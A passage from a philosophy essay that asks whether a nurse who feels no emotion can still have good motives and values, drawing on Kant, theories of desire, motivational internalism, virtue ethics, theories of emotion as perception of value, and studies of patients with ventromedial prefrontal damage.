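Kant reads the biblical command to love one's neighbour in the same way. He argues that nobody can command an inclination, so the command must concern a "practical" love that "lies in the will and not in the propensity of feeling", which means Nurse B can obey it.

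### Respect, moral feeling and the holy will

Kant's account of a good motive includes a feeling. He defines duty as the necessity of acting from *respect* for the law, and respect is a feeling. In a footnote, he anticipates the objection that he is taking refuge in something obscure. He replies that respect differs from other feelings because a concept of reason produces it, rather than anything outside us.

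In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant explains how the moral law produces respect. The law restrains our inclinations, and because inclinations rest on feeling, we feel this restraint as painful. The law also strikes down our self-conceit, which humiliates us. But self-conceit was an obstacle to following the law, and removing an obstacle to an activity helps that activity along. The humiliation therefore has a positive side, which is respect for the law that humbled us. Kant concludes that respect presupposes sensibility, the capacity for such feelings, and that a being without any sensibility could not have it.

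Nurse B has no feeling of respect, because she has no inclinations for the moral law to check and no conceit for it to humble. Whether she therefore lacks a moral motive depends on whether that feeling is what motivates moral action, which Kant scholars dispute. In a division that Borges adopts from earlier work, "affectionists" think that the feeling is the immediate cause of moral action and that the mere thought of the law would not move us without it. "Intellectualists" think that consciousness of the law moves us and that the feeling follows. Iain Morrison, an affectionist, holds that respect consists of pleasure and pain and motivates us through them. Borges agrees that respect is a genuine feeling but denies that it motivates us. She cites Kant's statement that if the law needs a feeling's help to determine the will, the action has only "legality" and not morality.

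In the same chapter Kant calls respect the only moral motive, which gives the affectionists some support. But the intellectualist reading better fits his account of how the feeling arises, because the law cannot humble a person's inclinations unless it already influences her will. On that reading, nurse B may still have a good motive even though she lacks the feeling it produces in creatures with inclinations.

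Kant's later work *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* is less favorable to nurse B. It defines moral feeling as our susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that what we do agrees or disagrees with the law of duty. Kant says nobody has a duty to acquire this feeling, because without it we could not be conscious of any obligation. He thinks everybody has it, and that a man entirely without it would be "morally dead", with nothing left of his humanity but animality. He adds that whenever we choose, the idea of an action leads to the choice through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure in taking an interest in the action. If that is true of everyone, no human being could be like nurse B.

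Kant's fear about the morally dead man, however, seems to be that the moral law no longer has any effect on him. In a human being, the loss of moral feeling would be a symptom of this. Borges finds Kant ambiguous here, since Kant calls moral feeling a susceptibility to being *moved* by pure practical reason but does not clearly say that the feeling does the moving. Kant's description of the morally dead man fits nurse C better than nurse B, because considerations about what she owes a patient have no effect on C, while B's conduct shows their effect every night.

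Kant also thought that a being could be perfectly good without moral feeling of this kind. A *holy will*, such as God's, wills what the law requires by its nature. The law applies to it, but "ought" does not, because commands are for wills that might do otherwise. In the *Critique* he says that the divine will has no motives. A "motive" here (recent translators prefer "incentive") is whatever brings a will into line with the law when its nature doesn't guarantee this. Moral feeling is part of Kant's account of imperfect agents, so lacking it is not a defect in every agent.

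Nurse B does not have a holy will, which could not want anything contrary to the moral law. She merely doesn't want anything contrary to it, and with a different history she might have cared about something else. But like a holy will, she has nothing to struggle against, and Kant explains why we should not count this against either of them. He thinks virtue is moral strength, and we can measure strength only by the obstacles it overcomes, so a human who struggles looks more admirable than a being who is never tempted. Kant adapts two lines by the poet Haller that rank man, with all his failings, above "angels void of will". He calls this ranking an illusion, in which we confuse our way of measuring strength with the strength itself.

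He did come to give ordinary warmth a role. A person who often helps others, and sees the help succeed, comes in the end to love them. Borges notes that he also recognises a conditional duty to use our natural sympathy as a means to active kindness. Nurse B has no sympathy to use, and on Kant's principles nobody can owe a feeling. (Critics who find acting from duty cold have more to say, and a later section takes up their arguments.)

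### What a desire is

To have a good motive, Nurse B needs something that moves her, concerns her patients, and does not have to be felt. A desire is the obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual effects of a desire through the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, and feels the urge to if she can't have one straight away. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and having it seems like a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects, if any, make Nora's state a desire.

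Michael Smith, who defends the view that to value something is to believe it valuable, treats a desire in *The Moral Problem* (1994) as a disposition to bring something about, given one's beliefs about how to do so. This lets him distinguish desire from belief by the tendency to act, where Hume used feeling. Suppose a nurse believes that a patient has water. When she sees that his jug is empty, she tends to lose the belief. But if she wants him to have water, she still wants it after seeing the empty jug, and goes to the tap.

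Smith argues that a desire need not be felt, and gives the example of John, who goes out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper at a particular stand, even though the same paper is sold at the same price along his route. The stand has mirrors behind the counter, and John would stop going if someone removed them. He wants to look at himself, although he hasn't noticed this desire and would sincerely deny it. The example is persuasive about particular desires, but it doesn't show that all of a person's desires could be unfelt, since John presumably enjoys seeing himself even if he doesn't know that this is why he comes.

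On Smith's theory, nurse B clearly desires her patients' good. Nurse A also wants them to be well, but only while she believes their welfare will earn her the bonus, so her underlying desire is for the money. Nurse C's case shows a weakness in the theory. The simplest version of her responds only to the bell. She would sit still beside a thirsty patient whose bell was broken, so she has no disposition to get him water by whatever means will work. But if a committee's list also covers broken bells, her behaviour matches nurse B's. Smith can then deny that she desires her patients' good only by denying that she has any beliefs for the disposition to work with.

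A bare disposition to act may also be too little for a good motive. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio that he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good in radios being on. Even if his disposition counts as a desire, it does not make his behaviour any more intelligible. Nurse B would resemble him if she simply found herself fetching water, even though her action would help someone. But she treats the patient's need as a reason, and can say what is good about his having the water. Her good motive therefore seems to consist of a disposition and some grasp of the point of what she does, neither of which is obviously a feeling.

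In *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder argue that intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, are brain states that commonly cause impulses to act, feelings, and effects on attention and learning. None of these effects is guaranteed, and they reject the view that desire is essentially a tendency to act or essentially a feeling. On their account, a state is a desire because of its link to the brain's reward system. To want something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, which means that representing the thing as having come about helps produce a signal that strengthens the habits and connections that led up to it. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses it more readily next time. In the same way, if seeing a patient comfortable makes nurse B a little quicker to notice dry lips on the next shift, his comfort is a reward for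 her, whether or not she enjoys it.

This theory can distinguish nurse C from nurse B without mentioning beliefs. C's responses are fixed, so a patient's recovery doesn't change how she will respond to the next patient. The recovery is therefore not a reward for her, and she doesn't want it. Nurse A is harder to place. Brains come to treat a reliable sign of reward much as they treat the reward, and after years of bonuses the sight of a contented patient may set off the same signal in her as the money does. But if that signal fades after the bonuses stop, she wanted the money.

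The theory's drawback is that it makes desire depend on a particular mechanism. Nurse B has intrinsic desires if she has a working human reward system, even if she is a zombie with no experience of any kind. But a nurse who reasons about her patients' needs and reliably acts on them, yet learns in some entirely different way, would want nothing. Ned Block would surely call that chauvinism. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that they are describing a natural kind, as chemists do when they say that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Their theory would then be a discovery about the desires of creatures like us, and would leave open whether something else could play the same role as desire in other agents.

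### Good will as a kind of desire

Arpaly and Schroeder build their account of good character on these states. They hold that complete good will consists in wanting what is right or good for its own sake and *correctly conceptualised*. Someone who wants only part of it in this way has partial good will. If the good were simply happiness, a person who wanted everyone to be happy would want the good under the right concept, but a person who wanted everyone to obey the king would not, even if obedience happened to make everyone happy.

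On almost any moral theory, the relief of suffering is part of the good, so nurse B has at least partial good will. Nurse A has none, as far as her work shows, and neither does nurse C. Gladness at a patient's recovery would normally be a sign of good will, because intrinsic desires normally cause such feelings, but it would not be part of the good will itself. This is the most direct support so far for the view that nurse B has a good motive, and it does not depend on her being an angel.

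A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the book's account has trouble with addicts. Addictive drugs act powerfully on the reward system, so on this account addicts should have intrinsic desires for drugs that far exceed their desire to do right. That should make them clear examples of bad agents, but most people don't see them that way. Arpaly and Schroeder's own example is a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. We condemn this, but probably less severely than if the parent had gone to watch a football match.

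If a strong link to the reward system does not fully express what an addict cares about, perhaps nurse B's link does not fully express what she cares about either. But many addicts wish to be rid of the desire and make plans against it, and we excuse them partly because so much else in them opposes it. Nothing in nurse B opposes her desire for her patients' good, and her reasoning supports it. The objection suggests that having good will depends on both how strong a desire is and how well it fits with the person's other aims, and nurse B's desire is strong and fits well with hers.

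### Judging without being moved

Nurse A, who teaches the hospital's course on honesty, says that patients have a right to the truth, but nothing except the bonus inclines her to tell it to them. Philosophers disagree about whether she could sincerely believe what she says. *Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. *Externalists* deny this, and hold that a person who judges that she ought to tell the truth will be moved only if she also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

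The test case is the *amoralist*, who judges correctly what morality requires and does not care. In a 1999 article, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes a man called Patrick who could help a victim of political persecution at almost no risk to himself. When an acquaintance tells him that he is morally obligated to help, he agrees but says he can't be bothered. She points out how small the risk is, and he answers that the risk isn't the issue. If Patrick means what he says, strict internalism is false.

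Internalists have often replied that Patrick does not quite mean what he says, and uses "obligation" only for what other people call an obligation. Smith compares him to a woman blind from birth who learns to name colours reliably with an instrument. Her reliable use of words like "red" does not settle whether she has fully mastered them. The comparison does not end the dispute, since an externalist will say that Patrick, unlike the blind woman, lacks nothing he needs to understand the word "obligation".

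Smith defends a weaker form of internalism, on which a person who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for people who are too depressed or exhausted to care about what they still judge to be right. It also allows that nurse A sincerely believes in the right to the truth, but it implies that she is practically irrational. A strict internalist would have to say either that her lectures do not express moral judgements, or that she has some faint motive to be honest which the bonus conceals. An externalist can accept that she means what she says. All these views can account for nurse B, who judges that she ought to help and is moved to do so. Nurse C has no motives at all, which gives a strict internalist a reason to deny that she expresses a judgement when she says "lying to patients is wrong". An externalist would need a different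 reason to deny this, such as that the sentence is only a fixed response.

### The charge of fetishism

Smith's best-known argument against externalism concerns good people rather than amoralists. Suppose a man intends to vote for one party until an argument convinces him that he ought to vote for its rival. If he is good and strong-willed, he will now want to vote for the rival. Smith thinks that motivation follows judgement so reliably in such people that the pattern needs explaining. Internalists explain it by the nature of moral judgement. Externalists have to explain it by a desire that the man already had and that would apply to any new conclusion he reached. The only plausible candidate is a desire to do what is right, *whatever that turns out to be*.

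Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends and children, and not merely because they want to do right and have worked out that these things are right. He thinks a person whose only basic moral concern was to do the right thing as such would have made a fetish of morality. Hume similarly thought we expect a father to look after his child from affection, a motive distinct from the sense of duty.

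Svavarsdóttir replies that externalists need not describe good people in this way. A desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for particular people, and it can lead someone to acquire a new concern that is not just a means of satisfying that desire. Suppose a colleague convinces nurse B that patients should hear even about harmless mistakes. B may start telling them because she wants to do right. A year later, she may tell them simply because it is their treatment and they would want to know.

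I think this answers Smith's argument as he states it. His objection still describes a possible fault. A nurse who helped her patients *only* in order to be a moral person would have something wrong with her values, and more feeling would not necessarily fix this, since she might feel very strongly about being a moral person. Nurse B does not have this fault, because her patients' needs motivate her directly.

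The dispute over internalism is about whether moral judgement guarantees motivation, not whether it guarantees feeling. Motivation in Smith's sense is a disposition to act, which John had in front of the mirrors without noticing it. A philosophical Vulcan who judged that she ought to help, and did, would satisfy the strictest internalist, while someone who wept over every victim of injustice but had no inclination to help any of them would not. (Philosophers have looked for real amoralists among patients with reduced emotion, whose cases come later.) Internalism would count against nurse B only if nobody could be motivated without feeling something, and Smith, who defends internalism, rejects that claim in his theory of desire.

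## Arguments that feeling is part of having good values

Even if nurse B has a good motive, her critics can argue on other grounds that good values require feeling. Some hold that feeling is part of responding well to people. Others hold that we notice what matters through emotion, or that our values would fade without it. One can accept any of these claims and reject the rest.

### Principle and the human gesture

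In "Morality and the Emotions", a lecture published in 1971, Bernard Williams complained that British moral philosophers had largely ignored emotion. He blamed this partly on Kant, and answered several Kantian reasons for denying that emotions have moral worth. One was that emotions are too capricious to rely on. Williams thought this was crude, because people can adjust an emotion in light of other considerations and still act from it. For example, a nurse who pities a groaning patient will pity him less when she learns that he is groaning at the football results. Williams also doubted that people who are treated kindly always think better of the giver when they learn that he was applying a principle, since they may have needed "some human gesture". Martha Nussbaum, in the *Boston Review* (2003), calls his account of Kant narrow in many respects because it ignores what Kant wrote about virtue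 and education. However, Williams's point about the gesture does not depend on his reading of Kant.

Michael Stocker gave the best-known example of this complaint in 1976. You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. You thank him for being such a good friend. He says he is only doing his duty, which you take for modesty until you talk more and realise he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because you are his friend. Stocker thinks, plausibly, that the visit lacks something of moral value.

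But Smith's first fault is that he lacks the right motive. If he had said that he came because you were bored and he wanted to cheer you up, you would be much less disappointed, even though he hadn't mentioned any feeling. A passionate devotion to duty would not make his visit less disappointing. Nurse B comes to the bedside because of the patient, so she does not share Smith's fault. You might still be somewhat disappointed, though, if Smith wanted to cheer you up but took no pleasure in seeing you, and a patient could make the same complaint about nurse B. She can hold a frightened patient's hand because she knows that frightened patients like this, but if he asks whether she is sorry for him, she has to say no, because she is honest.

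Kantians have replied to Stocker by describing duty differently. In a 1984 article, Marcia Baron argued that we are repelled in such cases by what we imagine going with the sense of duty, such as a lack of affection or a wish to do no more than a rule demands, and not by the sense of duty itself. Smith can go to the hospital out of affection, while his sense of duty serves mainly as a check on what he does from other motives. Barbara Herman gave an example of why affection needs this check. Someone who acts only from sympathy might see a man struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and end up helping a thief. These replies defend dutiful people who also have feelings better than they defend nurse B, since Baron's diagnosis suggests that Smith's lack of affection is part of what disturbs us.

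Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), holds that virtues are dispositions to feel as well as to act, and that feeling the right emotion toward the right people is good in itself, not just as a means to good conduct. In one of her main examples, children who grow up among racists learn to feel contempt, fear and suspicion toward certain people, and these emotions involve ideas about who is good and who is bad. An adult who has rejected the ideas may still have the emotions, and Hursthouse thinks he then falls short of full virtue, even if he acts well. That is plausible, but it shows only that bad feelings count against a person, and nurse B has none. Starkey, in *Emotion and Character*, complains more generally that philosophers who write on virtue, including Hursthouse, usually start from Aristotle's claim that a virtuous person has appropriate emotions and do not ask why it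 should be true.

Karen Stohr's "Moral Cacophony" (2003) gives a better reason to want good feelings and not just an absence of bad ones. Stohr argues that a virtuous person's feelings should fit her correct judgements of value, whether or not they make the right action pleasant. Her example is a company owner who must dismiss some employees to save the firm. The owner ought to find this painful, and we would think less of her if she didn't. Stohr uses the case against the claim, often made by Aristotelians, that a virtuous person finds right action easy and pleasant.

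This result is mixed for nurse B. She need not enjoy getting up at four in the morning, but she judges that a patient's death is a great loss and has no feeling that fits the judgement. Her defenders can say that she has no feeling that conflicts with it either. To find her at fault, a critic would have to show that the loss calls for a feeling as well as a true belief and whatever action might help.

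### Noticing what matters

Christine Tappolet, who with Rossi identifies valuing with having a sentiment, also thinks that emotions are perceptions of value. On her theory, as Kurth, Crosby and Basse explain in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* (2018), to feel disgust at meat full of maggots is literally to perceive it as disgusting. She supports this mainly by comparing emotions with the senses. Fear, like sight, is conscious and caused by things in the world, and we cannot decide to have it. Emotions can also be wrong, as sight can, since people sometimes laugh at what isn't funny and see blue where there is none.

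If she is right, nurse B seems to be blind to value, and has no feelings to correct her when her judgement goes wrong. Tappolet's example of such a correction is Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, to the slave hunters, but resists. His feelings respond to a fact that his judgement neglects, that Jim is a good friend who needs help. If nurse B had grown up with Huck's moral code, she would have no such resistance. The example is good evidence that feelings can be more accurate than judgement, but not that they usually are. Feelings can also reinforce a mistaken judgement, as they no doubt did when Huck's neighbours felt indignant at people who helped slaves escape.

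Kurth and colleagues doubt the analogy between emotions and the senses. Perception only informs us about the world, whereas emotions also feel good or bad, incline us to act, and can be irrational, as one would expect of states that shape how we respond to the world. Emotions also depend on other mental states. To fear a dog, one must see, hear, remember or imagine it. Tappolet's answer, as they understand it, is that we have only indirect access to the dog through fear, but direct access to its fearsomeness. They find it hard to see why our access to the two should differ. Anyone who can see the teeth and stance that make the dog dangerous already has what she needs to judge that it is dangerous.

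People often recognise a value while feeling nothing. A ward manager reading her tenth complaint of the day can see that a patient has suffered an injustice without being indignant. But she has been indignant before, and her ability to see the injustice may depend on that. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, thought in manuscripts from around 1911 that such cold recognition draws on earlier feelings. On his account, seeing a silent violin as beautiful means anticipating the pleasure of hearing it, so someone who had never enjoyed a sound could not see it that way. This is convincing for violins but less so for injustice, because the manager can tell, without anticipating any feeling, that a patient waited six hours while others with the same claim to treatment jumped the queue.

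Pain is a harder case for nurse B because she has never felt it. She has to learn how bad it is from patients who cry out, beg for relief and describe it to her, much as a doctor who has never had a migraine learns about migraines. Her knowledge is second-hand, but she knows enough to decide whom to treat first.

Tappolet's own view of value allows other ways of detecting it. She thinks that things can be shameful even if nobody can feel shame, but that someone who has never felt shame cannot *think* of them as shameful. If so, nurse B cannot think that a colleague's neglect of a patient is shameful. She can still think that it broke a promise and left the patient in pain for an hour, and these are good enough reasons to report it.

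According to a rival view, calling something disgusting means saying that it merits disgust. Kurth and colleagues think this view explains some disagreements better. They imagine a Peruvian who enjoys cooked guinea pig and an American who is disgusted by it. The two could agree about everything else and still disagree about whether it is disgusting. Nurse B would have to take other people's word for what merits disgust, and for what is shameful or funny, but not for whether someone is thirsty or has a right to know about a wrong dose.

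An agent who can judge value also has to direct her attention, since nobody can assess everything on a ward at once. Starkey argues that emotion does much to direct it. In one study he cites, people needed less contrast to see an object after glimpsing a fearful image. Other studies used the "attentional blink", in which people miss an item that appears a fraction of a second after another in the same place. They are less likely to miss the second item if it is emotionally significant, such as a fearful face. But they are more likely to miss it if the first item was emotional, so a nurse who is upset about one patient might overlook the next. These experiments test split-second perception, and fear more than compassion, so they give limited support to the claim that compassionate people notice more suffering.

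Things other than emotion can direct attention too. Herbert Simon described emotion as an interrupt system, which sets aside what a person is doing when something more urgent comes up. A drip alarm does part of that job. Herman described a more flexible alternative, "rules of moral salience", which people learn as they grow up. These rules lead them to see features such as another person's distress as morally relevant before they start to deliberate. Someone could follow such rules without feeling anything, but whether a human child could learn them without emotion is a question for psychologists.

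### Grief as acknowledgement

In *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value*, Müller argues that theories like Tappolet's are wrong to treat emotion as the way we detect value. When we say that a jury responded to a man's crimes with indignation, we give the jury's reason for being indignant. We cannot say in the same sense that Maria responded to a beautiful sunset with perception, because the sunset causes her to see it but is not her reason for seeing it. If emotions are responses to value, people must be aware of the value before they can respond to it, and on this view nurse B is not blind to value.

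Müller thinks emotion matters because we acknowledge value through it. To acknowledge something as a loss is to respond to it in the way appropriate to losses, and to do so because it is a loss. Suppose a woman sincerely judges that someone she loved is gone forever, but is unmoved. Müller says that she has not fully acknowledged the loss, and that her judgement is no substitute for grief, because judgement is a response to the truth of a proposition while grief is a response to the loss itself. If he is right, some events call for feeling, which Stohr's requirement seemed to depend on.

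However, one of Müller's illustrations of acknowledgement involves no emotion. Peter acknowledges his colleagues as colleagues by treating them as one should treat colleagues, and he does so because they are colleagues, not to win their favour. By this standard, nurse B acknowledges a patient's thirst when she brings him water because he is thirsty, while nurse A, who brings it for the bonus, does not. The theory counts against nurse B only where feeling is the appropriate response and no action can take its place. When a patient dies, she can wash the body, call his daughter and find out whether anyone made a mistake. If she owes him anything more, it can only be something like grief, which she cannot feel.

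Müller also thinks that emotions affirm the concerns behind them, and he compares them to legal sanctions. A thief is guilty from the moment she steals, but a magistrate's verdict makes her guilt count in law and affirms the law she broke. A law that no court ever applied might lose its force, and perhaps a value that never moved anyone would too.

### Whether values fade without emotion

Starkey claims that our sense of a value's importance diminishes over time unless emotions renew it, a process he calls "axiological entropy." An honest person gives truth more weight than her own advantage. If she were never ashamed of a lie, or indignant at someone else's, she would gradually give truth less weight. She would notice fewer occasions when it was at stake, and eventually stop being honest.

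This should worry even a hospital manager who cares only about reliable conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse without feelings at first gives truth a weight of 1 and avoiding an hour's paperwork a weight of 0.5, and that the weight of truth falls by 10% a year. After five years, or 1,000 shifts at 200 a year, it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, and her record is still faultless. During the seventh year it drops below 0.5, and she begins to lie whenever a lie would save her an hour's paperwork. The manager could not have predicted this from her first 1,000 shifts, because an estimate based on them is reliable only if her chance of failure stays the same.

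Starkey draws his explanation from the psychology of conditioning. In an experiment that Watson and Rayner published in 1920, a baby called Albert repeatedly saw a white rat while someone struck a metal pipe. The noise frightened him, and he came to fear the rat even without it, and then other white objects. Starkey thinks values can gain importance in a similar way, as indignation at one lie spreads to lying in general. Such a fear weakens if the rat keeps appearing without the noise, which psychologists call extinction. Starkey infers that truth likewise becomes less important to people who keep encountering lies without feeling any emotion.

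One baby's learned fear of a rat is weak evidence about how an adult comes to respect truth. Starkey also cites studies in which people's emotional responses to past events diminished over time, but these are not evidence that people's values fade too. A widow may feel only faint grief after ten years and still think marriage is as important as she ever did. Besides, conditioning needs only something that works as a reward or a punishment, and on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire, nurse B can have rewards that she doesn't enjoy.

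Starkey's clinical evidence has similar gaps. Some people with post-traumatic stress disorder become emotionally numb, and researchers have associated the numbing with callousness and antisocial behaviour. But the trauma might have caused all three, and Starkey notes that such people may still be capable of anger. He also cites psychopaths, who show little emotion at other people's distress and do not seem to appreciate the force of moral reasons. If they have been like this since childhood, they may never have acquired the values in question. Their case would then be evidence about how people acquire values, not about whether values fade.

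A better test would measure people's values before they lost much of their emotion as adults, then follow them afterwards. Starkey's claim predicts a gradual decline. If their conduct worsened suddenly, the loss of emotion must have done something other than let their values fade. If their conduct stayed the same for decades, Starkey would be wrong. The researchers would have to account for other things that might sustain a value, such as habits, promises, and colleagues who object to lies. A randomised trial of a drug that blunts emotion would rule out trauma as the cause, but it would have to run for years.

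Even a positive result would apply only to human beings. Starkey admits that we can imagine character traits without emotion, though we cannot imagine joy without it. When people act well while feeling nothing, he says, earlier emotions may have conditioned them to do so. He rejects the ideal of a character that depends on rational resolve alone, because an account of character should fit the psychology that humans have. These points give us reason to doubt that a human nurse could be like nurse B for long, but not to doubt the values of an agent whose priorities remain stable without emotion.

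### Vulcans and zombies

Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans are conscious but have no affect, so they help distinguish arguments about consciousness from arguments about affect. If nothing could move a Vulcan to act, a Vulcan nurse could hardly have good values. Kant seems to have thought that nothing could move such a being. In a lecture that Chalmers quotes, he says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them". Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking, and argue that different brain systems produce them and that each can occur without the other. This is good evidence that people can want something without liking it, but weaker evidence that a creature that has never liked anything could want something.

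Declan Smithies objects that even if Vulcans are motivated to act, they have no good reason for what they do. A Vulcan might fetch water because she believes that it is important to relieve thirst. If that belief is unjustified, it cannot justify her action. If it is justified, it only passes on support from whatever justifies it, which Smithies thinks must ultimately be affect. Chalmers answers that one could equally argue that mathematical beliefs need support from outside belief. Philosophers have several accounts of how those beliefs are justified, for instance that some are basic or that they support one another, and he sees no reason why beliefs about value should be harder to justify. This answers the regress argument, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that we can learn that pain is bad only by feeling it.

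Luke Roelofs responds to Chalmers by suggesting that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, which may be judgements about value as well as feelings. Roelofs is asking whose interests count, but one could draw the line for good values in the same place. A Vulcan nurse would then qualify, because her conscious judgement that a patient is thirsty moves her to fetch water, while a zombie nurse, who has no experience, would not.

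Not all of the arguments about feeling require conscious feeling. One test case is a zombie nurse with states that affect what she notices, learns and does exactly as compassion and grief would. (*Emotion and the function of consciousness*, a 1996 paper, argues that such cases are absurd, because the experience of an emotion is inseparable from its power to motivate. Winkielman and Berridge's drink experiments are some evidence against this.) Starkey's argument favours the zombie over the Vulcan. If emotions keep values in force by conditioning, they matter for their effect on learning, and the zombie's states have that effect. A Vulcan with an otherwise human psychology would lack it, so her values would fade even though she is conscious.

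A dying patient may want somebody to be sorry for him. A Vulcan nurse, who is conscious but not sorry, would disappoint him, and so would a zombie nurse, who has the effects of sorrow but feels nothing. He wants someone to feel sorrow for him, which requires both affect and consciousness. Noticing that he is thirsty seems to require neither, although on Tappolet's view, regarding his neglect by others as shameful requires both.

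Any agent needs some way to notice what matters and keep her priorities steady, but only facts about human psychology could make emotion necessary for this. Hursthouse's argument is also about human beings, since she bases the virtues on what makes someone a good member of our species. The claim that a death calls for grief might apply more widely, because it depends on the nature of the death and not on the psychology of whoever responds to it. Yet it is odd to say that a Vulcan has a reason to grieve when she cannot. Perhaps she is like a deaf man at a concert, who misses something worth hearing through no fault of his own. She would then respond to a patient's death less fully than a grieving colleague does, though she may have given the patient's life just as much weight and worked just as hard to save it.

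## People whose feelings are reduced

One could test Starkey's claim on people who lost much of their emotion as adults. Such people are rare, but neurologists have studied some with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes. Philosophers often cite these patients. They also cite psychopaths, whose emotional deficits usually begin in childhood, and autistic people, whom some philosophers have wrongly taken to lack feeling.

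### Patient EVR

The best-known patient, whom researchers call EVR, was the comptroller of a home-building firm. He was happily married with two children and respected in his community. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, he soon began a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on almost every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

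Eslinger and Damasio, who published the case in 1985, called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* stresses how he differs from someone who has been a psychopath since childhood and never learned to behave acceptably. EVR had learned to do so, and had behaved well for most of his life. In 1991 Saver and Damasio reported that in the laboratory he could still use this knowledge to suggest ways of handling a social problem and predict the result of each. According to Damasio, EVR remarked after one such session that he still wouldn't know what to do.

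EVR is poor evidence for Starkey's claim. The published accounts describe a change of personality after the operation, not a slow decline, so something other than fading seems to be responsible. It isn't even clear that his values got worse. His bad decisions hurt him at least as much as anyone else, and a man who cannot organise his week will let down people who still matter to him. Schneider and Koenigs report that other patients with this damage do badly when asked to run errands in a shopping centre, plan their savings or find a flat. In one experiment, such patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. These patients have lost abilities that people need to act on their values, whether those values are good or bad.

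### How much the patients feel

In 1990 Damasio, Tranel and Damasio showed emotionally charged pictures to patients with this damage and measured their skin conductance. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly, which is a common sign of emotional arousal. The patients responded less than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Later studies found similarly weak responses when patients listened to moving music or waited for a startling noise.

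A weak skin response shows that one bodily part of emotion is reduced, but not that the patient feels nothing. Patients' own reports of their feelings are inconsistent. Schneider and Koenigs cite a 1996 study in which patients reported much less negative emotion than before their brain damage, but also a 2011 study in which patients reported normal moods when researchers induced them, and more negative feeling in general. In one gambling experiment, patients reported little regret when the gamble they had turned down did better than the one they chose, but patients in another experiment reported normal regret. The reviewers suggest that the damage in the first group extended further to the side, into a neighbouring region that may matter more for regret.

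Patients may also feel some emotions too strongly. Schneider and Koenigs describe exaggerated anger, frustration and irritability along with reduced guilt, empathy and embarrassment. Among American veterans of the Vietnam War with penetrating head injuries, those with damage to this region were less likely to have depression and reported much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness, but they were as likely as others to report tiredness and poor sleep. These people still have some emotions, so none of them is a philosophical Vulcan. Someone with little guilt and a short temper would also make a worse nurse than nurse B, who feels neither guilt nor anger. The emotions the patients have kept may therefore contribute as much to their bad conduct as those they have lost.

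In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) found, contrary to their expectation, that patients with damage to this region did not avoid other people's feelings more than other participants did. The study compared 13 of these patients with 13 patients who had damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose either to concentrate on the feelings of a refugee child in a photograph or to describe the child's appearance. The patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for the healthy participants, and these differences were not statistically significant. A second task, about imagining someone else's reaction to a picture, also showed no difference between the groups.

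The patients seem at least as willing as anyone else to consider a stranger's feelings when given the choice. But the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference, and the researchers did not test whether these patients could empathise accurately or would help anyone. In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues cite, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they could give that person money. Healthy participants gave more to people they believed were suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. If these patients cared about the stranger, it did not affect how much they gave. Nurse B would have given more, because to her another person's suffering is a reason to help.

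### Sacrificing one person to save several

These patients' behaviour alone doesn't show whether they can still make correct moral judgements, the first of the four meanings of "good values". Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, with six patients who had damage on both sides of the region, twelve patients with damage in areas less important for emotion, and twelve healthy people. All of the first six had weak skin responses to emotional pictures. A neuropsychologist rated their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and family reports, and found all three severely impaired in five of them and more mildly impaired in the sixth.

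Participants read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to questions like "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were moral but "impersonal", such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups did not differ significantly on the first two kinds, but the patients were more likely to say yes to the personal scenarios.

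In eight of these scenarios, including one about abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it, all six patients and almost everyone in the comparison groups said no. The patients' answers differed in the other 13, in which harming someone would save several people. In one of these, a parent must smother a baby to save a group. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants. If a hypothetical healthy person had a 20% chance of agreeing to one of these sacrifices (odds of 0.25), a patient would have a chance of about 54% (odds of 1.175).

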